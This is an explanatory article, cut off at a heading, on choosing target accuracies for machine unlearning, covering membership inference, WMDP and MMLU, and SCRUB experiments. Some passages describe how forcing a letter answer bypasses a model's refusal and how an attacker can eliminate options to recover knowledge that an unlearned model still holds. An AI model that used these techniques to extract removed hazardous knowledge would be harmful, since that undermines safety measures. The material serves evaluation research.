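# Choosing the target accuracy on forgotten data: zero, chance, or a retrained model's level

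## What the three targets are and how they are measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. Developers use it when people ask a company to delete their data, as European data-protection law allows, or when some of the training data turns out to be mislabelled or biased. More recently, they have tried using it to remove knowledge useful for building weapons from language models. To check whether a model has forgotten the data, developers often measure its accuracy on that data.

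Suppose a company has trained a classifier to sort photographs, some customers withdraw 500 of their pictures, and an engineer runs an unlearning method on the model. Afterwards the model still labels 455 of the 500 pictures correctly. The engineer could judge this result against three targets, all of which researchers have used. The first is zero accuracy, on the view that a model which has forgotten a picture should get it wrong. The second is chance, the accuracy of guessing at random. The third is the retrained level, the accuracy of a model trained without the 500 pictures. By this last standard she may be satisfied, because such a model would have labelled about as many of them correctly.

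### The basic terms

The forget set is the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both. An unlearning method adjusts the original model's weights to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from new random weights on the retain set alone. Retraining is the safest way to remove the forget set's influence, but it is very expensive for a large model, and unlearning methods exist to avoid that expense. Research on small models, where retraining is practical, uses the retrained model as a reference for what an unlearning method should produce.

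Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that a model labels correctly. For a model f and a forget set of N examples, each an input x with its label y:

FA(f) = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer matches the label and 0 when it does not. Some papers report the complement, forget error, so a forget accuracy of 92% appears as an error of 8%.

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers, treats the retrained model's accuracy as optimal. It divides the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set by the retrained model's and measures how far the ratio is from 1, so a method is penalised for ending up below the retrained level as well as above it. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), the target depends on the purpose. If the labels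 in the forget set reflect a bias, the model should never give those labels, which means an accuracy of zero, but if the purpose is privacy, its error should be only as high as the retrained model's. The chance level appears in work on language models such as *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), where the hoped-for accuracy is close to 25% on a test with four options per question.

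### Forgetting 500 images and forgetting a class

The gaps between the three targets depend on what the model has to forget. Suppose a classifier is trained on 50,000 images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, which is the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. It correctly labels nearly all its training images and 92% of images it has never seen (these scores are invented).

If the forget set is 500 images drawn at random, the retrained model learns from the other 49,500. These still include thousands of cats, cars and aeroplanes, so it is about as good a classifier as before. The 500 images are new to it, but it should get about 92% of them right, or 460, give or take six, by generalising from similar images. A random guesser would get 50 right. The original model got all 500, so an unlearned model has to lose only 40 correct answers to match the retrained model, but 450 to reach chance. The engineer's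 455 is almost exactly what retraining would have given her.

If the forget set is instead all 5,000 cats, the retrained model learns from the other nine classes and never sees an image labelled "cat", so it never outputs that label. It classifies the cats as dogs, deer or something else, and its forget accuracy is zero however well it generalises. Chance is still 10%. The retrained level therefore equals the zero target and is 10 points below chance, whereas with the random images it was 82 points above chance.

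When the forget set consists of random images, one can estimate the retrained level without retraining by using held-out images of the same kind as a substitute. Kurmanji and colleagues use this estimate in their method. They push the model away from its original answers on the forget set while keeping it close to them on the retain set, and save a copy after every round. At the end, when error on the forget set is usually highest, they measure the model's error on held-out images with the same mix of classes. They then select the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

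### How a membership inference attack works

Accuracy measures only whether answers are right. Two models can label the same 460 images correctly but differ a good deal in confidence, and a model tends to be more confident about images it trained on. A membership inference attack exploits this tendency. The attacker looks at the model's loss on an image, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.99 yields a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.6 yields about 0.51. In the version that Cadet and colleagues describe, the attacker collects losses for equal numbers of forget-set images and images that were never in the training data. She fits a simple classifier to guess from the loss alone which group an image belongs to, then tests it on held-out losses. Because the groups are the same size, random guessing would be right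 half the time, so an attacker who scores 50% has failed to find anything in the losses that separates forgotten images from unseen ones.

The ten-class example shows how this affects the choice of target. Suppose the attacker has the 500 forgotten images and 500 new ones, and the model labels 460 of the new ones correctly. She calls an image forgotten if the model gets it wrong, which is a very crude rule.

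| Forget accuracy of the unlearned model | Forgotten images she identifies | New images she identifies | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 500 | 460 | 96% |
| Chance (10%) | 450 | 460 | 91% |
| Retrained level (92%) | 40 | 460 | 50% |

An attacker can thus identify the forget set if the unlearned model does too badly on it. Cadet and colleagues therefore use the score 1 − |2a − 1|, where a is the attacker's accuracy. The score peaks at 1 when the attacker's accuracy is 50% and falls as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction.

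A failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work. A stronger attack compares the unlearned model's output on each example with the outputs of many models that never trained on that example. This requires many extra models, so the same researchers try it only on unlearning methods that have already withstood the simpler attack.

### WMDP and MMLU

For language models, the corresponding test is usually an exam. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by academics and technical consultants. It contains 3,668 questions, which *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that precedes, borders on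 or forms a component of dangerous knowledge, and the developers removed whatever their experts flagged as sensitive.

Each question has four options, one of them correct. An invented question on a harmless subject, cheese-making, has the same form:

*Which ingredient makes milk set into curd for most hard cheeses?*
*A. Cornflour  B. Rennet  C. Baking soda  D. Gelatine*

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Li and colleagues give the model a question and take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything and has no way to abstain. If B is correct and gets 0.28 while the others get 0.24 each, the answer counts as correct, just as it would if B had 0.97.

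It also bypasses refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two chat models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. With the options, the most probable next token was nearly always a letter, even for questions that the same model mostly declined to answer without them. A WMDP score therefore reflects the model's ability to pick the right option, and a model that refuses every hazardous request can still score high. Other versions of the test let the model write its answer. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made implementation, prompts the model for a line ending in a letter and computes plain accuracy. A refusal earns no mark in this version, so the score can fall even when the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

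Uniform guessing yields 25% on average, but individual runs vary. On the 1,273 biology questions, about 95 out of 100 guessing runs would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4%. On the 408 chemistry questions, the range widens to about 21% to 29%, so a chemistry score of 28% is not by itself evidence of knowledge. For comparison, the four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) score between 78% and 86% on biology.

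It is easy to lower a WMDP score by damaging the whole model, so researchers pair WMDP with a second test, usually MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge in many academic subjects. Li and colleagues score both tests the same way, and chance is 25% on each. Unlearning should lower the WMDP score and leave the MMLU score unchanged; a model at 25% on both has lost far more than the hazardous material. Li and colleagues look in particular at the MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten ones, such as college biology and virology, because imprecise unlearning damages those first.

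### Forgotten documents and exam questions

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP "forget-set accuracy" and accuracy on MMLU "retain-set accuracy". In image classification, forget-set accuracy is measured on the examples that the model had to forget. With WMDP, the forget set consists of documents, and accuracy is measured on separate questions about the same subjects. Li and colleagues used biology papers from the PubMed database and passages on cybersecurity from the code-sharing site GitHub. They left chemistry out because they doubted that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Their unlearning method never had access to the questions, since they wanted it to remove a whole area of knowledge and not a list of answers.

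Suppose the forget set were every specialist article on cheese-making. A model trained without them might still answer the question about curd correctly, because cookbooks in the retain set mention rennet, and a model that knows cornflour from sauces and baking soda from cakes can rule those options out. Its score depends on what the remaining documents teach about neighbouring subjects and on how much the options hint at the answer, and neither can be determined from the forget set. Held-out examples don't solve this problem as they did for random images. Held-out pictures could stand in for forgotten ones because the two differed only in whether they were in the training data, but exam questions are all new to the model already, and its score depends on which documents it has read. A membership inference attack also concerns the documents. It can test whether a certain article was in the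 training data, but a failed attack on the articles does not show how the model will do in the exam.

Koh and colleagues use both kinds of test in their experiments, WMDP and TOFU. TOFU is a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a small model on the whole collection and then make it forget some of the authors, so the forget set consists of the test material itself, and training a reference model on only the other authors takes little compute. In one comparison, the original model gave the key words of the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.957, and the retrained model, which had never seen those answers, still gave them 0.415. On TOFU, Koh and colleagues therefore judge an unlearned model by how close it is to the retrained one. On WMDP, where they have no retrained model, they count lower accuracy as better.

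The chance level is one divided by the number of answer options. Measuring the retrained level on WMDP would require training a language model from scratch without the hazardous documents. The closest available substitute is a data-filtered model, which its developers pretrained after removing documents on the topic.

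## Theoretical arguments for each target

Suppose a digit classifier has to forget the number 9, and its operator deletes the output for that digit. The classifier now labels every picture of a 9 as some digit from 0 to 8, so its accuracy on nines is zero. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, use this case to ask whether the classifier has forgotten anything, since the network may still contain everything it learned about nines but have no way to output it. They define forgetting to cover anything an attacker could compute from the weights, and it follows from this definition that the target accuracy is the retrained model's.

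### Indistinguishability from retraining

Golatkar and colleagues call any such computation a readout function. Forget accuracy is a readout function, and so is the time a model needs to relearn the forget set. Training depends on random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so they compare distributions of models instead of single models. Let w be the trained weights, S the unlearning method, D the full training data, Dᵣ the retain set and f a readout function. The method succeeds with respect to f if

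KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dᵣ) ) = 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The first distribution comes from training on all the data and then unlearning. The second comes from training on the retain set alone and then applying S₀, any procedure that doesn't use the forget set. If S₀ changes nothing, the second distribution describes retrained models. When the two distributions are identical, an attacker who sees the readout can only guess whether the model ever trained on the forget set.

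A later definition tolerates small differences. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate it from earlier work that borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set R of possible models,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

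and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε and δ both at zero, the two distributions are identical.

Neither formula includes a target accuracy, but one can be derived from them. In the earlier example of 500 withdrawn photographs, the retrained model labels about 460 correctly. Let R be the set of models that label fewer than 400 correctly. Retraining almost never produces such a model, so an unlearning method may produce one with a probability of at most about δ. The same reasoning applies if R is the set of models that label all 500 correctly, so the definition rules out forgetting too much as strictly as forgetting too little.

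Matching a retrained model's accuracy also lets a model keep whatever it can learn from the retain set. As Golatkar and colleagues remark, anyone who has seen other faces can infer that the deleted ones probably have two eyes. Unlearning has to remove only the additional information that the forget set alone could supply. When they deleted 100 images of one class, their retrained models misclassified only 15.3% of those images for a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% for CIFAR-10.

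### The Streisand effect

The other main argument for the retrained level is that unusually low accuracy on the forgotten data can reveal that it was deleted. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

The researchers measured confidence rather than accuracy, using the entropy of the model's output. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls on one class and highest when every class gets an equal share. The original model was very confident about the forget set, and a retrained model was less so. After the researchers fine-tuned the original model with random labels on those images, the entropies clustered around the value for random guessing, quite unlike what they expected of a model that had never seen the images. An attacker could find images that somebody had tried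 to delete by looking for ones on which the model is unusually undecided.

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* that a model can leak information by being "consistently & maximally incorrect" about the forgotten examples alone. In their example, a model has to forget Boeing aircraft but keep other aeroplanes. A model trained without Boeings would still call most of them aeroplanes. If the unlearned model calls them mushrooms or animals while it labels other unfamiliar aeroplanes correctly, an observer will suspect a deliberate deletion. They add that such a model must still have the information that identifies a Boeing, since it uses that information to be wrong. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) gives a more general version of the argument, in which any significant discrepancy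 between the unlearned and retrained models could count as a risk.

Researchers usually direct this argument at the zero target, but the original evidence counts just as much against chance, because the model appeared to be guessing on the images that were exposed. This is somewhat of a problem for Chundawat and colleagues, whose method trains the model to imitate a network with random weights on forgotten examples. When they made CIFAR-10 classifiers forget a whole class, their models classified between 4% and 10% of that class correctly, while the retrained models classified none of it correctly. They present this result as better protection for privacy, but it looks like a flaw by their own standard of closeness to the retrained model.

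### Different purposes, and the case of hazardous knowledge

Kurmanji and colleagues accept the Streisand argument for privacy but not for every use of unlearning. Their target is the retrained model's accuracy when the purpose is to protect privacy, and zero accuracy when it is to remove biases. They also consider a third purpose, resolving confusion between two classes when some training images of each are labelled as the other. The mislabelled images form the forget set, and the unlearned model should stop confusing the two classes on both new and old images.

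For isolated labelling errors, zero and the retrained level are nearly the same. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model can memorise that label, but a model that never trained on the picture would not call it a chair. The two targets differ when the retain set contains the same fault. Suppose a firm trains a model on past hiring decisions that were unfair to women and identifies only some of the unfair records. A retrained model would learn the bias from the unfair records that remain and repeat the unwanted labels, so the retrained level would be too lenient.

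Removing hazardous knowledge, which is not among the three purposes, resembles removing a bias because the developer objects to what the model can output, whoever supplied the data. Detecting the removal also does less harm than it would in a privacy case. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans of patients with a stigmatised illness, and one patient has her scan deleted. Somebody with a copy of the scan could notice that the model fails oddly on it and conclude that she had been a patient there. A developer who removes knowledge about pathogens from a language model may well announce it, in which case detecting the removal reveals nothing new and exposes nobody.

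Even so, detection may matter here, because an announcement names only a topic, while the model's behaviour can reveal which passages were in the forget set. If the model fails in a peculiar way on exactly those passages, an attacker can feed it thousands of passages and pick out the ones that the developer considered dangerous. As in the Boeing example, a peculiar failure also suggests that the model still recognises the material, which gives the attacker reason to try to recover it. These are reasons to avoid strange outputs on hazardous passages, but they don't show that the model should score as high as a retrained one.

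Matching a retrained model also requires choosing which retrained model to match. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. If the training data contains 10,000 virology papers and the forget set has 1,000 of them, a model retrained without the 1,000 would still learn virology from the other 9,000, and matching its accuracy would leave the hazard in place. For dangerous knowledge, Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compare with a model that never trained on any of the 10,000. For the same reason, they consider a membership inference attack on the 1,000 papers unsuitable for testing whether dangerous knowledge has been removed.

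Triantafillou and colleagues say informally that the unlearned model should predict the forget examples no better than a model that never learned the concept. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires the two models to be indistinguishable, so the unlearned model can't do worse either. For hazardous knowledge, the looser version seems easier to defend. A model that does somewhat worse than the reference is no more dangerous, although it may also have lost permitted knowledge. Both versions need a clear boundary around the topic. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, because models don't learn them from any particular subset of the data. Parts of cybersecurity may raise the same problem, since much of what an attacker needs can be learned from ordinary programming texts.

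### Objections to the retrained level

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that closeness to a retrained model proves nothing, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest developer could replace every batch in the training log that contained a deleted example with another batch that has nearly the same effect. The log would then describe a run that produced the same model without using the deleted example. If unlearning only requires weights that could be reached without the deleted data, this developer has achieved it without changing the model.

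Thudi and colleagues compare the trick to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks. When one friend wants his bricks back, the builder leaves the castle standing and gives him identical bricks that belong to someone else. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that outside auditors need to verify a developer's claim to have carried it out. This is a serious objection where a company must prove to a customer that her data played no part in the model. It has less force for hazardous knowledge, because if a model can help somebody build a weapon, it matters little which documents it learned from.

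Thudi and colleagues argue that matching a retrained model is not enough to prove unlearning. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, argue that requiring a match would also exclude valid models. A retrained model depends on the training procedure as well as the data, so a developer who changes the procedure gets a different model that is equally free of the forget set. The paper's extreme example is a network with random weights, which contains nothing from the forget set but differs enormously from the usual retrained model and would fail any test based on similarity.

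An untrained network is useless, and Golatkar and colleagues had already noticed that replacing all the weights with a constant satisfies their definition. They therefore combine it with a penalty for errors on the retain set, which excludes useless models but still leaves many acceptable ones. Retrained models vary even with a fixed procedure. The CIFAR-10 error of 19.3% mentioned above is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The retrained level is therefore better treated as a range, since an unlearned model that differs from a single retrained model by three points may be no further from it than a second retrained model would be.

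In practice, whoever checks the unlearned model seldom has a retrained one to compare it with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions that rely on this comparison "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence that does not need the retrained model.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

If researchers fix the training procedure, a forget accuracy within the range of retrained models is necessary for successful unlearning. It is not necessary if any procedure counts, as Goel and colleagues maintain, and it is not sufficient in either case. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence between two distributions of readouts is at most the divergence between the distributions of weights. Models with the same distribution of weights must therefore have the same distribution of accuracy, but the converse does not hold.

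A model can match a retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten data without forgetting anything. For example, the original model might label all 500 withdrawn photographs correctly, while a model retrained without them labels 92% correctly. An engineer could then add a filter to the original model that recognises 40 of the photographs and outputs a wrong label for each, which would lower its accuracy to exactly 92%.

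It also matters which 40 photographs the model gets wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure of memorisation that compares two probabilities for each training example x:

mem(x) = Pr[correct after training with x] − Pr[correct after training without x]

For an ordinary picture of a cat, the score is close to 0, because the model can learn enough from other cat pictures to recognise it. For a very odd picture, the score can be close to 1. A retrained model would therefore make most of its mistakes on the odd pictures. An unlearned model that failed on 40 ordinary pictures and still recognised the odd ones would match the retrained model's accuracy, but it would retain information it could only have learned from the forget set.

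An average hides such differences. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises evaluations for relying on averages, and instead runs a separate attack on each example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar criticism of unlearning methods, which in effect optimise for a good average. In that paper's evaluation, the attacker must tell whether a model was retrained without a person's data or unlearned it.

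Adding further measurements helps but does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues prove that two networks with arbitrarily close weights and test error can still differ greatly in fairness and in how well they withstand inputs designed to fool them. In experiments on tabular data in *RULER* (2026), the method of Chundawat and colleagues passed the tests on the model's outputs at all three forget-set sizes. But when the forget set was 1% of the data, the method pushed the internal representations of the forgotten records further from the retain set than four other methods did.

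*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) gives a starker example from class forgetting, where a retrained model scores zero on the forgotten class. After forgetting with the Boundary Shrink method, accuracy on ten forgotten classes, each tested separately, was between 0% and 10%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features, scored between 36% and 78% on the same classes. Some of the probe's accuracy may not come from leftover knowledge, because features learned from other classes would also help a probe on a retrained model.

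### Zero on a four-option test

The zero target has a special problem on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, because a model that guesses will get some questions right. Guessing among four options misses each question with a probability of 0.75, so the probability of missing 100 in a row is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. A model that gets all 100 wrong is therefore not guessing, and something in it must be related to the right answers.

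An attacker can exploit this. Suppose a model always gets the earlier question about cheese wrong, and its first answer is cornflour. She removes cornflour and asks again with the other three options. The model picks baking soda and then gelatine, and she removes each in turn, leaving only rennet, the correct answer. If she can see the probabilities and the right option always has the lowest, she needs only one query. To her, this model is as useful as one that scores 100%. This is the Boeing argument again, except that here one can calculate how unlikely an innocent explanation is.

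Accuracy slightly below chance reveals much less than zero accuracy does. If a model answers a fraction a of four-option questions correctly, an attacker who picks at random among the three options it rejected will be right (1 − a)/3 of the time. That is 33% at a = 0 but only 26.7% at a = 20%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The argument does not apply to class forgetting, since a classifier can score zero on cats without knowing anything about them if it never uses the label "cat". On a multiple-choice test, the model does use the letters A to D, and even one that always answers A will score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly. A model that writes its answers can also score zero without knowing them, by declining every question.

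These considerations favour chance over zero. If a model's answers are statistically independent of the right ones, it scores 25% on average, and an attacker learns nothing from them. But a score of 25% does not prove that the answers are independent. A model could use retained knowledge to answer 318 of the 1,273 biology questions on WMDP correctly and to avoid the right option on all the others, and it would still score 25%.

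### How far from 25% a guesser can stray

A guesser gets each question right with probability p = 0.25, so the standard error of the score on n independent questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1875/n)

For n = 1,273 this gives 0.0121, or about 1.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, which for biology is between 22.6% and 27.4%. A score of 20% is about four standard errors below 25%, and fewer than one guesser in 50,000 would score that low. With the 408 chemistry questions, the standard error is 2.1 points, and about one guesser in a hundred would score 20% or less. Researchers who try dozens of settings and report the lowest chemistry score may well get 20% by chance.

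A biology score of 20% therefore needs an explanation, but hidden knowledge is only one possibility. The formula assumes that guesses are unrelated to the position of the right answer. If damage makes a model answer C every time, and C is right in only 20% of the questions, the model will score 20% even with no knowledge of biology. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the options. If the score stays at 20%, the model is responding to the content of the options. It may be avoiding answers it can identify as correct, or partial learning may be leading it to choose plausible wrong options. Partial learning is a poor explanation for a score of zero, though, because it would have to mislead the model on every question.

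By the same calculation, a biology score of 30% is about four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model is almost certainly not guessing at random. But as with the question about curd, it may have reached that score without the specialist knowledge.

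## Experiments that compare unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones

Researchers can retrain a small image classifier from scratch without the forgotten images and measure its accuracy on them directly. When the retain set still contains other images of the same classes, this accuracy depends on which images they remove, even if the dataset and network are the same.

### Random and worst-case forget sets

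Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, removed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the rest. When they picked the tenth at random, the retrained model misclassified 5.56% of the removed images. They then searched for the tenth that would be hardest to unlearn, and a model retrained without those images misclassified none of them. The pattern was the same with other datasets and networks.

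| Dataset and network | Retrained model's error on a random forget set | Same model's error on new test images | Retrained model's error on a worst-case forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.56% | 5.83% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.28% | 5.62% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.06% | 25.46% | 0.13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 36.40% | 36.33% | 0.78% |

For random forget sets, error on held-out test images is within half a point of the retrained model's forget error in every row. This supports using held-out images to estimate the retrained model's forget error when the forget set is random, but the estimate would be badly wrong for the worst-case sets.

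To find a worst-case set, Fan and colleagues give each training image zᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which expresses how firmly it belongs in the forget set. The weights must add up to the size of the forget set. The search then solves two nested problems:

minimise over w: Σ wᵢ × loss(θ(w), zᵢ) + γ‖w‖²

where θ(w) is the model that minimises Σ (1 − 2wᵢ) × loss(θ, zᵢ)

The inner problem trains a model to do well on images with a weight near 0 and badly on images with a weight near 1. The outer problem shifts weight towards images on which this model still has a low loss despite the attempt to make it forget them. The γ term keeps the search stable. After about 20 rounds, the researchers select the images with the largest weights.

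The images in the worst-case forget set are largely redundant given the rest of the data. A network trained only on the remaining images did about as well on the test set as networks trained on subsets chosen by other researchers' methods for selecting useful data. On CIFAR-100, with 5% or 10% of the images removed, it did better than a network trained on all of them. In a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, blond women made up a large part of the worst-case forget set. Blond hair and being female are correlated in that dataset, so a model can easily learn these cases from the remaining examples.

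Fan and colleagues regard such images as the hardest to forget, because even a model retrained without them still recognises them, and they ask whether retraining should still be called exact unlearning. Under Golatkar and colleagues' definition, however, the right forget accuracy for these images is close to 100%, because they added almost no information that the rest of the data lacked. A model that still classifies them all correctly may therefore have already forgotten everything it learned only from them.

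Some unlearning methods raise the error on forgotten images far too much when the forget set is the worst case. Boundary Shrink gives each forgotten image a wrong label and trains the model on it. When a ResNet-18 had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, this method produced a forget error of 5.72%, close to the retrained model's 5.28%. On the worst-case tenth, its forget error was 29.75% when it should have been zero, and its accuracy on new test images fell to 72%, compared with almost 95% for the retrained model. One would expect this if the relabelled images look like thousands of others that the model should still classify correctly.

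The opposite happened with CF-k, which in this experiment fine-tuned only the last layer of the network on the retain set. Its error on the random forget set was 0.02%, so it had forgotten almost nothing. On the worst-case set its error was zero, as it should be. CF-k would therefore look excellent if tested only on worst-case sets, as would Boundary Shrink's forget accuracy if tested only on random ones.

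### The SCRUB objective and the rewinding rule

SCRUB, an unlearning method from Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes error on the forgotten data as high as it can, which is useful for removing a bias. When the purpose is privacy, it then adds a correction. Experiments with and without the correction show what happens when a model's error on the forgotten data exceeds that of a retrained model.

SCRUB starts from a copy of the original model. For each image x, it measures how far the copy's output has moved from the original's:

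d(x) = KL( original model's output for x ‖ current model's output for x )

It then adjusts the copy to minimise

(α/Nᵣ) Σ d(x) over the retain set + (γ/Nᵣ) Σ loss(x, y) over the retain set − (1/N_f) Σ d(x) over the forget set

Here Nᵣ and N_f are the sizes of the two sets, and α and γ are weights the developer chooses. The first term keeps the copy's outputs on the retain set close to the original's. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which also trains the copy to label those images correctly. The last term has a minus sign, so training moves the copy's outputs on the forget set away from the original's.

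In practice the terms conflict, and the researchers found that the loss oscillated when they optimised all of them together. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set to increase the distance there and a pass over the retain set to repair the damage. It finishes with some extra passes over the retain set. When the researchers left out the retain passes, the model got worse at everything.

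This objective doesn't refer to a retrained model. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so every pass over the forget set pushes the copy further away, even after it has gone far enough. Only the choice of when to stop can keep the forget error at a suitable level. The rewinding rule makes that choice by going back to the saved copy whose forget error is closest to the error on held-out images of the same classes. If the forget error after successive rounds were 0%, 12%, 31%, 58% and 72%, and the final copy misclassified 29% of the held-out images, the rule would select the third copy, with its error of 31%.

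### A membership test on 100 forgotten images

Kurmanji and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The forget set was 100 images from a single class, and thousands of other images from that class stayed in the retain set. Their attacker used the model's loss to try to distinguish the 100 images from unseen images of the same class. They used the same class because the attacker could otherwise have succeeded just by telling classes apart. The figures are averages over three runs.

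| Model | Forget accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Rough prediction from forget accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 70.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Original | 100% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| SCRUB, final copy | 28.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| SCRUB, after rewinding | 80.7% | 58.7% | 55.0% |

SCRUB without rewinding made the forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. The final copy's test error was 17.0%, about the same as the original model's 17.4%, so general damage to the model does not explain the result. The final copy's accuracy on the forgotten images was 28.3%, still well above the chance level of 10%. Lowering it to chance or zero would presumably have exposed the images even more.

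The last column of the table gives the attacker's calculated accuracy, assuming that every model labels 70.7% of new images of this class correctly and that the attacker looks only at whether the label is correct. Her accuracy is then 50% plus half the gap, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy on the forgotten images and its accuracy on new ones. The original model is 29 points above the retrained level, and SCRUB's final copy is 42 points below it. The calculated figure is within seven points of the measured one for every model, so the difference in accuracy seems to account for most of what the attacker could detect.

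Over-forgetting is worse for privacy than leaving the model alone only when the unlearned model ends up further below the retrained level than the original was above it. If SCRUB had stopped 15 points below the retrained level, the same calculation would give the attacker 57.5%, compared with 64.7% against the original model.

Results from a second network, All-CNN, show how much the outcome depends on where SCRUB stops. Its final copy classified 67% of the forget set correctly, overshooting the retrained model's 73.3% by only about six points. The attacker's accuracy without rewinding is 51.0% in the paper's appendix and 54.3% in its main table, either of which is little better than guessing.

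In a larger experiment, the same researchers made a VGG-16 network forget ten images of one CIFAR-100 class. One of the methods they tested was their own version of Chundawat and colleagues' method, which trains the network to imitate a random one. After ten passes through the data (epochs), the network classified only 4% of those images correctly, compared with 81% for the retrained model. The attacker was right 77% of the time, compared with 58% for the original model. This agrees with the result for SCRUB but is weaker evidence, because the attacker's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points over ten runs and Chundawat and colleagues recommend a single epoch. After one epoch, the attacker did slightly better than against the original model when the forget set had ten images, and slightly worse when it had 20.

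Rewinding brought the attacker's accuracy on the ResNet-18 down from 78.0% to 58.7%, but it was less precise than these averages suggest. The forget accuracy after rewinding had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over only three runs, so at least one run must have ended far from the average. The rule can choose only among the copies the method has saved, so if forget error jumps from 5% to 40% in one round, no copy will be close to 29%.

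### When held-out images give the wrong target

The held-out images used in the rewinding rule must match the forget set's classes, as the results of Kurmanji and colleagues show. The retrained ResNet-18 misclassified 29% of the 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images but only 17% of the whole test set, because the forgotten class was difficult. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the forgotten class was easy, and the retrained model misclassified 19% of the forgotten images but 38% of the test set. A developer who used the overall test error as the target would have stopped much too early on CIFAR-10 and much too late on CIFAR-100.

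Even when test images come from the right classes, they may differ from the forgotten images in other ways. The worst-case forget sets are an extreme example, because their images were so typical that a retrained model recognised nearly all of them. On Tiny ImageNet, the retrained model misclassified 35% of new test images but less than 1% of the forget set. Adjusting an unlearned model until it misclassified 35% of the forget set would add thousands of mistakes that a retrained model would not make.

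A real deletion request is very unlikely to be a worst-case forget set, because Fan and colleagues needed an optimisation procedure to find one. But real requests aren't random samples either. If someone withdraws 300 photographs of the same unusual dog, the retrained model will probably find held-out pictures of other dogs easier to classify, so an estimate of its accuracy on the 300 based on those pictures will be too high. If someone withdraws holiday pictures of the Eiffel Tower, the estimate will be too low, because the retain set is full of nearly identical pictures.

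The rule also measures the held-out error on the final SCRUB copy, after heavy unlearning. This assumes that the copy has forgotten as much as it can, so whatever it gets right on held-out images must come from the retain set. That is plausible, but training a model away from its answers on 100 dogs may also make it worse at recognising new dogs. The target error would then be too high, and detecting this would require a retrained model for comparison.

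Kurmanji and colleagues also describe cases where SCRUB fails to reach the target. They tune it to avoid harming performance on the retain set and validation images, which sometimes stops the process while forget error is still too low. Rewinding can't help then, because every earlier copy has an even lower forget error.

### A separate target for each image

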